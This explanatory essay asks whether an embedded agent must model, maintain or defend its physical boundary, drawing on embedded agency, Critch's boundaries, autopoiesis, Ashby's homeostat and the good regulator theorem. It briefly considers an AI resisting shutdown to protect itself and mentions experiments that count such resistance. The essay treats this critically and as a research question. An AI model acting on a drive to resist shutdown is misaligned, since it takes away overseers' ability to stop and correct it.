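# Must an embedded agent model and maintain its own physical boundary?

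## What is an embedded agent, and what counts as its boundary?

An embedded agent is made of the same kind of parts as its environment, and its environment can change it. Every real agent is embedded, including dogs, delivery robots and programs running on servers. A program has no body in the everyday sense, but it depends on chips that can overheat and a power supply that someone can cut. The term distinguishes these agents from the decision-maker described in many formal theories of rational choice, which stands outside the world, receives observations through one fixed channel and sends actions back through another. Nothing that decision-maker does can break its sensors, overwrite its memory or burn out its processor, because the theory includes none of these parts.

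Considering the hardware again raises three questions. Must a competent agent represent its own hardware? Must it maintain that hardware without help? If it does either, will it come to protect itself, including against people who want to switch it off?

Writers usually introduce the subject with two characters from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game and no move in it can alter the brain he uses to choose moves.

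Emmy is part of the real-world environment she acts in. She has no separate function to feed inputs into, and whichever action she takes is another fact about that environment. Alexei can walk his video game character into lava to see what happens, but Emmy would not survive the same experiment to use what she learned.

Demski and Garrabrant give four characteristics of an agent in Emmy's position. It has no well-defined input and output channels. It is smaller than its environment, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. It can reason about itself and improve itself, and it consists of parts similar to those of the environment. They warn against treating these characteristics as separate. Emmy can improve herself because she consists of parts, and a world much larger than she is may contain copies of her, which makes it hard to say where her outputs go. They call agents like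 Alexei dualistic, and their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments.

Later papers formalize parts of this picture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) modifies AIXI so that each agent predicts its own behaviour together with the environment's, which makes its beliefs about itself and about the world depend on each other. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) places the agent inside the environment's own state space. Three parts of the environment's state serve as the agent's input $x$, its output $y$ and its internal state $\theta$. The output is $y = \pi(x;\theta)$, the internal state updates to $\theta' = u(x;\theta)$, and the environment's ordinary dynamics carry out both steps. The number of values $\theta$ can take limits what the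 agent can remember and compute, which gives a precise version of Emmy's smallness.

The update rule also assumes a boundary that lets the outside world affect $\theta$ only through the input $x$. A physical agent has no such guarantee, since a dropped wrench can damage a robot's memory directly, bypassing its camera. Whether a real agent has a clean boundary depends on how one defines "boundary".

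### Three senses of "boundary"

In the most familiar sense, an agent's boundary is material. The agent's substrate is the set of physical parts that carry out its sensing, memory, computation and action. Its physical boundary is whatever separates those parts from the rest of the world, such as a membrane, skin or casing. An observer can see this boundary, though sometimes only with a microscope.

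A boundary can also be a statistical separation. The outside affects the inside only by way of certain intermediate variables, and once an observer knows those, further facts about the outside do not improve a prediction of the inside (statisticians call such a set of variables a Markov blanket). Andrew Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, builds a definition of living systems on this idea. Critch divides the state of the world into an environment $E$, an interior $V$, and a boundary with two parts: a passive part $P$, which the environment mainly drives, and an active part $A$, which the interior mainly drives. The inward leak at a given moment is then the conditional mutual information

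$$I(V_{t+1},A_{t+1};\,E_t \mid V_t,A_t,P_t),$$

that is, how much the environment now still reveals about the next interior state and the next action to someone who already knows the interior and the boundary. Zero means a perfect separation in that direction, a matching quantity measures leaks outward, and real systems only come close. Nothing in the definition obliges the parts to occupy distinct regions of space. Among the examples that *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]* collects from Critch, a firewall around a local computer network appears next to the cell membrane and human skin.

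An agent's boundary can also be set at the limit of what its choices control. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, conventionally treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. By that rule, a robot's motors, linkages and cameras are outside the agent, as are an animal's muscles. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots run by general-purpose AI models, draws the boundary much further out. It defines the agent as the model, the software that runs it and the body, "wherever each of them runs", and includes the body because the agent can change it, for instance by choosing or designing a new gripper. Both conventions depend on what the agent can change, but they place the body on opposite sides of the boundary because the first concerns change at will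 and the second concerns redesign between rounds of development.

An agent's control may even extend beyond a single body. Suppose two robots run Emmy's source code and have had the same experiences. Demski and Garrabrant note that whether Emmy should act as if her decision controls both robots depends on how one draws the boundary around "yourself". In functional decision theory, an agent chooses the output of the function it computes. Critch describes such an agent as drawing its boundary around every part of the world that runs the same function.

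These three boundaries can fall in different places for one machine. For example, a robot that sorts parcels in a warehouse might run its main model on a processor that its owner rents from a cloud company. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a robot divided in this way. Its large model sits in the cloud and answers in under 160 milliseconds, and a smaller decoder on the robot's own computer turns the answers into movements. The full path from raw observation to a batch of motor commands takes about 250 milliseconds. The reasons for the split are mostly size and speed. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) compares a robot model of about 7 billion parameters with an action predictor of 7.4 million that runs on board in real time. It puts the average round trip to the cloud at about 100 milliseconds, while the fast control loop has only tens of milliseconds.

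A warehouse parcel robot's casing holds its cameras, its motors and a small computer. The processor that picks its actions is in another city, in a locked server room that someone else controls. The robot's physical substrate is therefore in two places, and a boundary drawn around the casing leaves out most of the hardware that chooses its actions.

The statistical separation follows the flow of information instead. The remote model learns about the warehouse over the network, so the network traffic is a better candidate for its boundary than the robot's shell. Even this boundary is incomplete. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a local server can support several robots but adds transmission and scheduling delays. The same is true of a rented server shared by many customers. If another customer's requests delay the robot's next movement, they have affected its behaviour without passing through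 any of its sensors.

The robot's choices mostly control the gripper, though *Physical AI* also points out that a safety filter or speed limit can alter a command after the model has produced it. Through the gripper, those choices control the parcels. They don't control the rack, because the robot can't replace a failed fan there or pay the bill. If copies of the same model drive forty robots, then under functional decision theory, all forty may fall inside the boundary.

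A robot can stop working as an agent without any part inside its casing failing. In December 2024, Embodied, the maker of a companion robot for children called Moxie, announced that it was closing. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* said this was because a funding round had fallen through. Gizmodo reported that Moxie needed a constant connection to cloud servers, and Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that the company expected every Moxie to stop functioning, probably within days.

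### Maintaining, modelling and defending a boundary

What an agent does about its boundary is a separate question from where the boundary lies. The agent may maintain it, which means repairing or renewing it. Living cells do this, and they also produce their own membranes, as part of the self-producing organisation that biologists call autopoiesis. *Membrane Tension Regulation is Required for Wound Repair* describes how a tear in a cell's outer membrane lets in calcium from outside, which starts the repair. According to *Role of calcium-sensor proteins in cell membrane repair*, proteins that respond to calcium then detect the injury, and within seconds small lipid sacs called vesicles gather at the site. The vesicles fuse with the inner surface of the membrane, which adds material and reduces the tension on it. The cell does not need to consult a model of its membrane at any step, or to compare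 the results of patching the tear and leaving it alone.

The cell can still be said to have a model in a thin sense, an attributed model, which an observer can consistently read into a system's states whether or not the system consults anything. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that whenever an agent keeps things within a chosen set of good states, an observer can interpret it as holding beliefs about its environment and updating them as sensor readings arrive. They accept that this applies even to a doorstop, which has one state and does nothing. An observer may credit it with a single unchanging belief, that the door is in one of the permitted positions. They call such a model trivial. The model depends on the observer's interpretation as much as on the doorstop, and the observer also chooses which system to treat as the agent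 and where its boundary runs.

An explicit model requires more of the agent, which must be able to consult it to predict the results of actions it has not taken. A robot has an explicit model of part of its body if it works out, before lifting a crate, that the load would strip a gear in its wrist. The robot may have no way to replace the gear, so an agent can represent its hardware without maintaining it. The reverse is also possible, since the cell maintains its membrane without representing it explicitly.

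Defending a boundary, or self-protection, is different from modeling or maintaining one. It means preventing others or the environment from damaging, stopping or changing the agent. A cell that patches a hole repairs the damage but has not prevented it. Similarly, a robot could store a full diagram of itself and replace its own worn joints every month without resisting when a technician reaches for the off switch.

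### The argument from competence to self-protection

Some writers think agency and self-maintenance go together. The essay *Does robust agency require a self?* maintains that an agent able to cope with a changing or hostile environment must actively maintain a "self" distinct from that environment, and suggests that future machine intelligence may have self-preservation as its main drive. It calls this speculative. Its "self" is a process of self-production rather than a piece of equipment, so it would take a separate argument to show that an agent must maintain its casing or processors. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) similarly starts with agents that must maintain themselves, can fail at it, and therefore need rich causal models of themselves and the world. But because it takes the self to be "delimited by reliable control", it holds that the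 self can grow to include other agents, and that concern for them can follow.

Applied to hardware, the argument is a chain of four claims:

1. Competence needs self-regulation. An agent that is to act well in a world that can damage it must keep some of its own variables, such as temperature or battery charge, within limits.
2. Self-regulation needs a model.
3. The model must include the agent's own substrate.
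4. An agent with such a model will protect itself.

The most direct evidence on whether competence requires self-regulation comes from how cells and animals stay alive, and from whether any competent machine leaves its upkeep entirely to others. Such a machine would be a counterexample. The parcel robot is an obvious case to examine, since the cloud company cools and repairs the processor that makes most of its decisions.

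The evidence on whether self-regulation needs a model comes from theorems and from simple artificial creatures that researchers have built to perform tasks with no apparent model. The sense of "model" matters here because a theorem about attributed models would support a different version of the chain than a theorem about explicit ones. Only an explicit model lets an agent work out in advance how a shutdown would affect its plans.

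The evidence about the substrate is partly formal and partly experimental. The formal evidence comes from the analysis of agents such as AIXI, whose models leave out their own hardware. The experimental evidence comes from robots that attempt the same task with and without a model of their bodies, ideally after something has broken. Virgo and colleagues attribute to a regulator a model of its environment, even when it regulates its own internal state. Whether that model covers a rented processor therefore depends on whether the observer counts the processor as part of the regulator or part of its environment.

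The last claim, about self-protection, concerns motives. Decision theorists can work out which goals an agent can better achieve by staying in operation, and experimenters can give AI agents the chance to resist a shutdown and count how often they do. But the count alone isn't enough to determine why an agent resists. It might do so because stopping would leave its task unfinished, because its training or instructions led it to resist, or because it values its own continuation. An experiment has to vary these possible causes separately to tell them apart.

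## How does a living cell produce and repair its own boundary?

A cell can patch a torn membrane without using a model of it. One explanation is the theory of autopoiesis (from the Greek for self-production), which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the early 1970s. *Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components, which take part in that same network and make it a distinct unit in the space where they exist. In a cell, the processes are chemical reactions. Some of the molecules they produce drive further reactions, and others form the membrane that holds the cell together.

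Like a cell, a car factory is a network of production processes, but it produces cars. Other firms build its walls and presses, and the walls stay standing when production stops. Varela and colleagues call a system allopoietic if its product is something other than itself. Their example is the ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins. Ribosomes consist partly of proteins that ribosomes made, but a ribosome as a whole comes from processes other than the one it carries out. A system that makes some of its own parts can therefore still be allopoietic, as a robot that printed its own replacement fingers would be.

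The definition also leaves out reproduction. A mule is alive though it cannot breed, and Varela and colleagues argue that a living unit has to exist before it can reproduce. In *A Factory that Makes Itself*, his introduction to a reprint of their paper, the cognitive scientist Randall Beer notes that most scientific answers to "what is life?" list either the ingredients of living things or their typical characteristics, such as metabolism and growth. Autopoiesis instead defines life by its organisation, so a system made of quite different materials could in principle qualify.

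### The 1974 simulation

To show this organisation at work in something simpler than a cell, Varela and colleagues programmed an artificial chemistry on a square grid. At the start the grid holds one or more catalyst particles ($K$), and substrate particles ($S$) fill every other position. ("Substrate" here is the chemist's word for raw material, not the agent's hardware.) A third kind of particle, the link ($L$), appears only once the simulation is running:

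$$K + 2S \rightarrow K + L, \qquad\qquad L \rightarrow 2S.$$

The reaction on the left is production, in which two adjacent substrate particles next to a catalyst can fuse into a link. Each catalyst makes at most one link per time step. Because two particles become one, the reaction leaves a hole that other substrate can move into. The reaction on the right is decay, in which each link has the same small probability of disintegrating in every time step, whether or not it has bonded to anything.

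Links that meet can bond. Each link can form at most two bonds, which must be at least 90 degrees apart, so links join into unbranched chains, and a chain can close on itself to form a ring. Particles move at random, except for links in a chain, which don't move. Substrate can pass through a chain that is one link thick, but catalysts and free links cannot.

When a link decays in a ring that has closed around a catalyst, it leaves a gap with a loose end on each side. If the loose ends are close enough, the program bonds them directly to each other. Otherwise, the gap stays open until a free link drifts into it. Free links are plentiful inside the ring because substrate keeps seeping in, the catalyst keeps turning it into links, and the links can't get out through the intact stretches. When a free link stops next to both loose ends, the bonding rule attaches it to both, closing the ring.

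A free link bonds at the gap because the links on either side can each form one more bond, not because anything directs it there. No variable in the program stores the ring's shape, its length or whether it is closed, and each rule depends only on a particle and the positions near it. Varela and colleagues write that the autopoietic organisation is "neither represented nor embodied" in the reaction rules. The same rules also produce open chains that maintain nothing, whereas the ring traps the catalyst and the free links and so keeps itself supplied with replacement parts.

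This kind of repair is slow and depends on luck. Varela and colleagues report that no viable ring forms unless the decay probability is below about 0.01 per step, and that a ring needs roughly ten links to enclose any space. A ten-link ring at that decay rate loses a link every ten steps on average. A longer ring loses them more often, which limits how large a ring can grow. The catalyst can also drift out through a gap before a link fills it, and the ring then loses its source of new parts.

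The catalyst never decays, and no process in the simulation makes one. The last step of Varela and colleagues' six-step test for autopoiesis allows this, since it accepts components that the system does not produce as long as they are permanent and necessary for producing the others. Real cells, however, must build new enzymes because their old ones wear out.

The published rules were also incomplete. McMullin (1997), in *Computational Autopoiesis*, reviewed the algorithm to rebuild the simulation and found significant discrepancies between it and the results published with it. The original FORTRAN code, which Varela allowed him to publish, contained an interaction that no earlier description of the model had mentioned. McMullin and Varela (1997) call this interaction chain-based bond inhibition, and found that autopoiesis depends on it in their own version of the model.

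The likely reason is that, under the printed rules, any two free links that meet can bond, and bonded links don't move. Links made inside a ring could therefore lock together into useless chains before any of them reached a gap. A rule that stopped free links from bonding near an existing chain would keep them available for repairs. This inhibition rule is just another interaction between particles, so adding it doesn't support the idea that some part of the system represents the membrane. But the correction does show that self-repair is harder to achieve than the 1974 paper implied, because production, bonding and decay are not sufficient. For 23 years, the printed account of the best-known example left out a rule that was necessary for it to work.

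### Precariousness and closure of constraints

If the catalyst in the simulation stopped working, no new links would form and the ring would soon fall apart, because at a decay probability of 0.01 a link survives for a hundred steps on average. A system is precarious if its parts would decay in this way once its own activity stopped. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, treat precariousness as a core concept of enaction, the approach to cognition that grew out of autopoiesis, and they distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, explain that a system can have systemic fragility only if it emerges from some underlying material and can fall back into that material when it loses its integrity. When a cell dies,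 for example, only its chemicals remain.

Unlike a living cell, a parcel robot would remain nearly intact if someone switched it off and left it in a cupboard for a year. Some writers think an artificial agent would have to be precarious before its goals could be its own, but today's robots consist mostly of parts that keep their shape without the robot's help.

Precariousness explains why a cell must keep working, and closure of constraints describes what that work consists of. A constraint, in this literature, is a structure that channels a process and outlasts it. An enzyme speeds up a reaction and remains available for the next one, and a membrane channel steers ions across the membrane without turning into anything else. But enzymes and channels wear out over longer periods and must be replaced. In a system with closure of constraints, the replacements come from processes that other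 constraints in the same system make possible. For example, enzymes make the lipids that renew the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials close enough together to react.

The system is closed only in this respect, since it still takes in food and energy from outside. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, stress that the constraints act, decay and come back on different timescales, and that a diagram of their dependencies leaves this out. They use closure to distinguish a cell from a flame, a hurricane or a thermostat, which can also show stable or recurrent behaviour. A person sets the thermostat's target temperature, whereas the cell's parts have a function because they help maintain the organisation that rebuilds them. By this standard the 1974 ring is only partly closed, because it renews its membrane but never has to renew its catalyst.

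### Adaptivity

In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that autopoiesis is too coarse to describe an organism, because a system either has the autopoietic organisation or lacks it. As *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (Beer, 2014) summarises the objection, autopoiesis supplies one norm, survival or disintegration, and so cannot define what it means for a living thing to be doing better or worse. Organisms, however, respond to trouble before it kills them. Di Paolo therefore adds a second requirement, adaptivity, which is an organism's capacity to detect that it is approaching the limits of its own viability and regulate itself to avoid them.

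The 1974 ring does not adjust its activity to its condition. Its catalyst makes at most one link per step, whether the ring is intact or missing three links, so damage gets repaired but does not start or speed up any process. A real cell does adjust to some extent, since calcium leaking in through a tear triggers a repair that would not otherwise have started. A bacterium that swims towards sugar while it still has energy to swim is a better example, because it acts before anything has broken.

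McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2025), in *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology*, describe the limits geometrically. The states in which a cell counts as alive form a viability region, an idea they trace to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby and his "essential variables", and the cell dies when it crosses the region's edge. They also show that a cell inside the region can be on course to die. A yeast cell with plenty of glucose but no other nutrients that support growth is alive, yet it rapidly produces reactive oxygen compounds that will kill it. They call such a cell only transiently viable. The example illustrates Di Paolo's point, because a biologist who checked only whether the cell was autopoietic at that moment would find that it was and miss the problem.

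Their survey also shows why a cell's distance from its limits is hard to define. In most computer models, the modeller decides where those limits are. One simulation of *E. coli* counts a bacterium as dead once a hole in its membrane passes a critical size. Other models use a threshold for oxygen or for the energy-carrying molecule ATP, and some have no explicit condition for death. Real cells have also recovered from stages of self-destruction that biologists had thought irreversible.

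Cells can also destroy themselves. In apoptosis, a form of regulated cell death, enzymes called caspases digest the cell from within, and its remains break up into small packages that don't provoke the immune system. McShaffrey and colleagues point out that such processes often respond to the needs of surrounding cells. The machinery that registers a cell's condition can therefore end the cell as well as preserve it, so a cell's ability to repair its membrane doesn't show that it has a drive for self-preservation.

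### The glider

Beer doubts that adaptivity needs to be added to autopoiesis separately. His test case, a glider in the Game of Life, is simple enough to examine completely. The game is a grid of squares, each on or off. At each step, an off square turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, an on square stays on if two or three are, and every other square turns off or stays off. A glider is a pattern of five on squares that regains its shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. It alternates between two forms, which Beer calls the wedge and the rocket.

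The glider in Conway's Game of Life persists because each arrangement of squares produces the next, although no square moves, so Beer treats it as a toy model of a self-producing system. He counts the off squares immediately around the five on squares as part of the glider because the pattern fails unless they are off, and they serve as its boundary. Beer and colleagues later mapped the glider's whole organisation as a network of 352 local processes with 5,912 dependencies between them.

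Another 24 squares surround this boundary, and they can be on or off in $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$ ways. Beer tested both forms of the glider in every one of these surroundings, and 16,683,428 of them destroy both forms. The wedge survives in 72,440 and the rocket in 22,496, so 99.57 per cent of the surroundings destroy the wedge and 99.87 per cent destroy the rocket.

The disturbances that a glider can survive fall into six classes according to their effect on it. Two classes have no effect on its course. The others change its form, orientation or direction, and the largest, with 34,816 members, sends a glider in the wedge state back the way it came. The effect also depends on the glider's state. For example, one class of surroundings redirects a wedge but destroys a glider in the rocket state.

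These survivable interactions make up the glider's cognitive domain, Maturana and Varela's term for the set of all interactions a system can undergo without losing its identity. Beer admits that this is an odd use of "cognitive" and offers "domain of interactions" as a more neutral term. The idea is that a system can "know" a feature of its surroundings only by changing in response to it and surviving the change. The glider can distinguish six kinds of surroundings among nearly 17 million. This requires neither a nervous system nor a model in any sense stronger than the attributed one.

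Those figures cover a single step. When Beer let the surroundings evolve by the same rules as the glider, most of the survivors soon died too. Of the 72,440 surroundings that a wedge survives for one step, it survives 4,458 for two steps and 2,241 for more than ten. *Resilient Life* (2020) perturbed many self-maintaining patterns in the same game and also found that resilience is rare, though some structural features improve it. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, illustrates one of the exceptions. If two extra squares turn on in the boundary of a block, a stationary pattern, the block returns to normal after one update.

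Beer uses the glider to answer Di Paolo. A disturbance that the glider survives leaves it in a new state, and that state determines what it can survive next. Some situations are therefore better for the glider than others, even though it has no added mechanism for telling them apart. Beer concludes that dynamics alone is enough for adaptivity.

Beer's numbers support only half of this. A glider has better and worse states, but no tendency to correct towards the better ones. A wedge can survive more than three times as many surroundings as a rocket can, but an undisturbed glider switches between the two forms at every step, and nothing keeps it a wedge when a dangerous pattern is close. Beer may still be right about richer systems, where the same organisation can take an enormous number of forms and some of the transitions between them might steer away from danger, but the glider is too simple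 to show this.

### Does sensing danger amount to a self-model?

The 1974 ring is stronger evidence than any real cell that cells maintain their boundaries without models, because a reader can inspect every rule and confirm that none uses a representation of the membrane. The ring shows that a boundary can maintain itself without an explicit model, at least under very mild conditions, where raw material is everywhere and the only damage is random decay at a rate below one per cent per step. It gives no reason to think the same method would cope with an attacker, or with a shortage that the system had to anticipate.

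Unlike the ring, real cells have a genome, which looks like a stored description of the cell. López-Díaz and Gershenson take up the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee's idea that the symbols in a living system help build the machinery that interprets them. If DNA is a representation, then cells do represent part of their own substrate. But genes mostly specify how to make proteins, including the enzymes that make lipids. They don't record where the membrane is torn, so a cell can't use them to locate the damage. Even if a genome is a recipe for the boundary's parts, it is therefore not an explicit model of the boundary.

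Another objection accepts that cells lack models but holds that this doesn't matter, because a system that only maintains itself is not an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson draw roughly this distinction. They consider a system autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints, and an agent only if it also adjusts how it interacts with the environment in anticipation of possible futures. If they are right, the ring shows that self-maintenance does not need a model, but it remains open whether agency needs one.

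Someone who thinks that all self-regulation needs a model can also use Di Paolo's requirement to support this view. An adaptive organism responds differently as it nears its limits, so something inside it must vary with its own condition. If that internal state also guides what the organism does next, the organism is using information about itself, which on a modest definition is already a tiny self-model. This model can be wrong, which many philosophers treat as a mark of representation. For example, a bacterium that follows a chemical that usually accompanies food will follow it just as readily when there is no food.

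But such mistakes are possible because the organism senses a proxy, so it is doubtful that it senses its actual distance from failure. Beer and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which agents stayed viable without sensing their essential variables directly, as long as they could sense an adequate proxy, although such behaviour may be more fragile. Other work they cite found that adaptivity doesn't require explicitly sensing the limits. The glider is affected by its immediate surroundings, but the exact position of its viability boundary also depends on squares one layer further out, which it cannot sense, so only an observer who can see the whole grid can tell how close it is to that boundary.

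A proxy is also a poor substitute for a model in prediction. The calcium level inside a torn cell rises because of the tear, but it does not encode the shape of the membrane or the consequences of a repair that the cell has not begun. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, face a similar choice over the word "goal" and use it permissively. They count a cell's set point, the value that its regulation returns it to, as a goal, and add that this need not involve any "I know what my goals are". One can use "self-model" just as permissively, provided one accepts the same limitation.

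How much support biology gives the argument from competence to self-protection depends on the definition of a self-model. If any internal signal that tracks an organism's condition and guides its behaviour counts as a self-model, then every adaptive cell has one, and the claim that self-regulation needs a model becomes true almost by definition. If a self-model has to be explicit, a cell repairing its membrane is a counterexample to that claim. The broader definition avoids the counterexample but doesn't support the later step to self-protection, which needs an explicit model. Suppose the parcel robot returns to its charger whenever its battery drops below 20 per cent. Its battery gauge gives it a self-model in the broader sense. But a technician reaching for the power switch doesn't change the gauge's reading, so the robot keeps sorting parcels until the power goes off.

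## Does staying within safe limits require a model?

The parcel robot keeps its battery charge within limits by returning to its charger when the battery runs low. Ashby used the term "essential variables" for quantities that must stay within limits if a system is to survive. A mammal's include body temperature and blood sugar, and the robot's would include battery charge and processor temperature. A regulator is a system that keeps chosen variables within limits despite disturbances. In the late 1940s Ashby built a regulator, the homeostat, that could recover from a fault without a model of what had gone wrong.

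Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) describes the homeostat, which had four identical units. Each had a pivoted magnet on top whose angle set the current that the unit sent to itself and the other three. The four angles represented essential variables. Depending on how the connections were set, a push on one magnet either died away, and all four returned to the centre, or grew as it travelled round the circuit until the magnets swung to the ends of their range.

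Each unit also had a stepping switch with 25 positions, where each position gave the incoming current a different strength and direction. Ashby took the values from a table of random numbers. While a magnet stayed near the centre, its switch stayed in place. When the magnet strayed too far, the switch moved to a new position every few seconds until the magnet came back. Four switches allow $25^4 = 390{,}625$ combinations, and the homeostat stopped at the first stable one it reached.

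Ashby could then reverse a connection by hand, so that a current that had steadied the magnets now drove them apart. The magnets left their limits, and the switches stepped until they reached a combination that was stable with the wire reversed. Each switch responded only to whether its own magnet was out of limits, and nothing in the homeostat registered which wire Ashby had changed. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* reproduces a passage in which Ashby draws the biological lesson that genes can supply a mechanism that will "inevitably tend to adapt" to whichever environment acts on it.

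The homeostat changes its settings only after a variable has left its limits, so this method suits a system that can survive going outside them. A robot that has rolled off a loading dock cannot try another setting. The search for working settings can also take a very long time. If 40 parts each had an even chance of being right on any try, and all had to be right at once, the search would need about a trillion tries on average, or roughly 100,000 years at three seconds each. Ashby answered that large systems mostly settle part by part, which keeps each search short.

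### Conant and Ashby's theorem

Two decades later, Ashby came close to the opposite view. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove that a regulator must make a model. In their set-up, disturbances act on a system, putting it in some state $S$. The regulator produces a response $R$, and $S$ and $R$ together determine an outcome $Z$. In their example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The disturbances include the wind and the bird's angle of flight, $S$ covers the bird and the gun, $R$ covers what happens in the hunter's brain, and $Z$ is a hit or a miss.

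Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z),$$

which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied. A regulator is optimal if no other makes $H(Z)$ smaller. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator gives exactly one response to each state of the system, so that $R = h(S)$ for some function $h$. This function is what they mean by a model.

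To prove this, suppose that in one state an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards the response with the more likely outcome makes the outcomes more unequal, which lowers the entropy. For example, two outcomes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.97 bits, which falls to 0.88 bits at 0.7 and 0.3. The regulator therefore wasn't optimal. So in any given state, every response that an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. A designer can keep one of those responses for each state and drop the others without changing the results, which leaves a function from states to responses.

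The argument proves only that some optimal regulator is a function of the system's state, which is weaker than the title's claim. Suppose the parcel robot has two equally good grips for a box and picks between them at random. Its results are as good as any regulator's, but its choice of grip isn't a function of the box. Conant and Ashby concede this point in their comments on the theorem, where they call such regulators "unnecessarily complex". Virgo and colleagues credit the mathematician John Baez (2016) and the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) with pointing out that the argument therefore doesn't prove the title's claim.

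The larger problem is how little the theorem requires of a "model". Wentworth criticizes this in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth 2021), where he tries to repair the result. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* quotes him as saying that the claim is "simply false" if making a model means, as it usually does, reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them. Imran Thobani gives an example in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. A golfer putts on a green that slopes so steeply towards the hole that every shot goes in. The simplest regulator holds the putter at one angle, say 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. A constant angle is still a function of the hole's position, so by the theorem's standard it is a model of that position.

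Thobani also notes that a regulator can minimise entropy by forcing the outcome to one bad value. For example, a robot that crushes every parcel has perfectly predictable results. A defender can reply that Conant and Ashby only meant to measure how tightly a regulator holds an outcome, and left the choice of outcome to its designer. That seems fair, but it means that a regulator can be "good" in their sense without keeping anything alive.

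The homeostat is not a counterexample, because Conant and Ashby put it in a lower class of regulator, which responds to errors rather than to their causes. A cow regulates its temperature in both ways. A centre in its brain responds to error by generating heat only after the blood has cooled. Nerves in its skin respond to the cause by detecting cold air, so when icy air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby call control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", since it can never remove all variation from the outcome.

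Responding to causes doesn't require an explicit model either. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) describes how the bacterium *E. coli* turns down its respiration genes when the temperature rises, which prepares it for the loss of oxygen that usually follows. If oxygen loss stops following warming, the bacteria can evolve to weaken this response over generations. The response is built into the genetic network, and a single bacterium can't examine it or try out alternatives.

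According to *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the original theorem concerns only the relation between a regulator's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't establish what is inside the regulator. It also has little bearing on self-models, because $S$ is by definition everything relevant except the regulator. If the regulator is a centre in the cow's brain, $S$ can include the cow's blood and muscles. The centre's responses will then be a function of the state of the cow's body, but the centre will not be part of what it models.

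### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more precise result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published for linear systems in 1976. The usual summary is that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment, but *The Internal Model Principle* says that "every word needs a footnote" in that sentence.

An example with one variable shows what the principle means. Let $x$ be the number of degrees by which a robot's processor exceeds its target temperature. A steady workload heats it at a rate $d$, it loses heat to the air at a rate $ax$, and a fan removes heat at a rate $u$:

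$$\frac{dx}{dt} = d - ax - u.$$

Suppose the fan speed is proportional to the error, $u = kx$. The temperature then settles where heating and cooling balance, at $x = d/(a+k)$. If $d$ is 6 degrees per minute and $a+k$ is 2 per minute, the processor stays 3 degrees too hot, because the fan runs only while there is an error.

An engineer can remove the remaining error by adding a variable $m$ that accumulates it, so that $u = kx + m$ and $dm/dt = cx$ for some positive constant $c$. As long as the processor is too hot, $m$ grows, and the system settles at $x = 0$ and $m = d = 6$. The stored value $m$ is the internal model, because it equals the heat load and, like the heat load, stays constant without further correction. If the heat load rose and fell in a regular wave, the controller would need a component that oscillated at the same frequency.

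Wonham (2018) argues that a very wide class of regulators, linear or not, must have an internal model if they regulate perfectly. The set-up has a source of disturbances (the workload), a plant (the processor and its surroundings) and a controller. In Thobani's restatement, the proof needs four assumptions:

- The error goes to zero, at least in the long run.
- The states of the plant and controller are functions of the state of the source.
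- Someone who saw the controller's whole history under perfect regulation could work out the source's initial state.
- Once there is no error, the controller runs on its own, without input from the plant.

Different states of the source therefore correspond to different states of the controller, and the controller's changes mirror the source's. The fan controller meets this standard because each value of $d$ produces a different value of $m$.

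Survival is much less demanding than perfect regulation. An animal or a processor only has to keep its temperature within a certain range. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* that a controller working with noise and a margin of error must keep reacting to the noise, so it never meets the proof's requirement that it run on its own. They also find it hard to justify the assumption that, once regulation has succeeded, each state of the source determines the state of the entire system. The principle therefore doesn't cover most of the regulation that keeps an agent alive.

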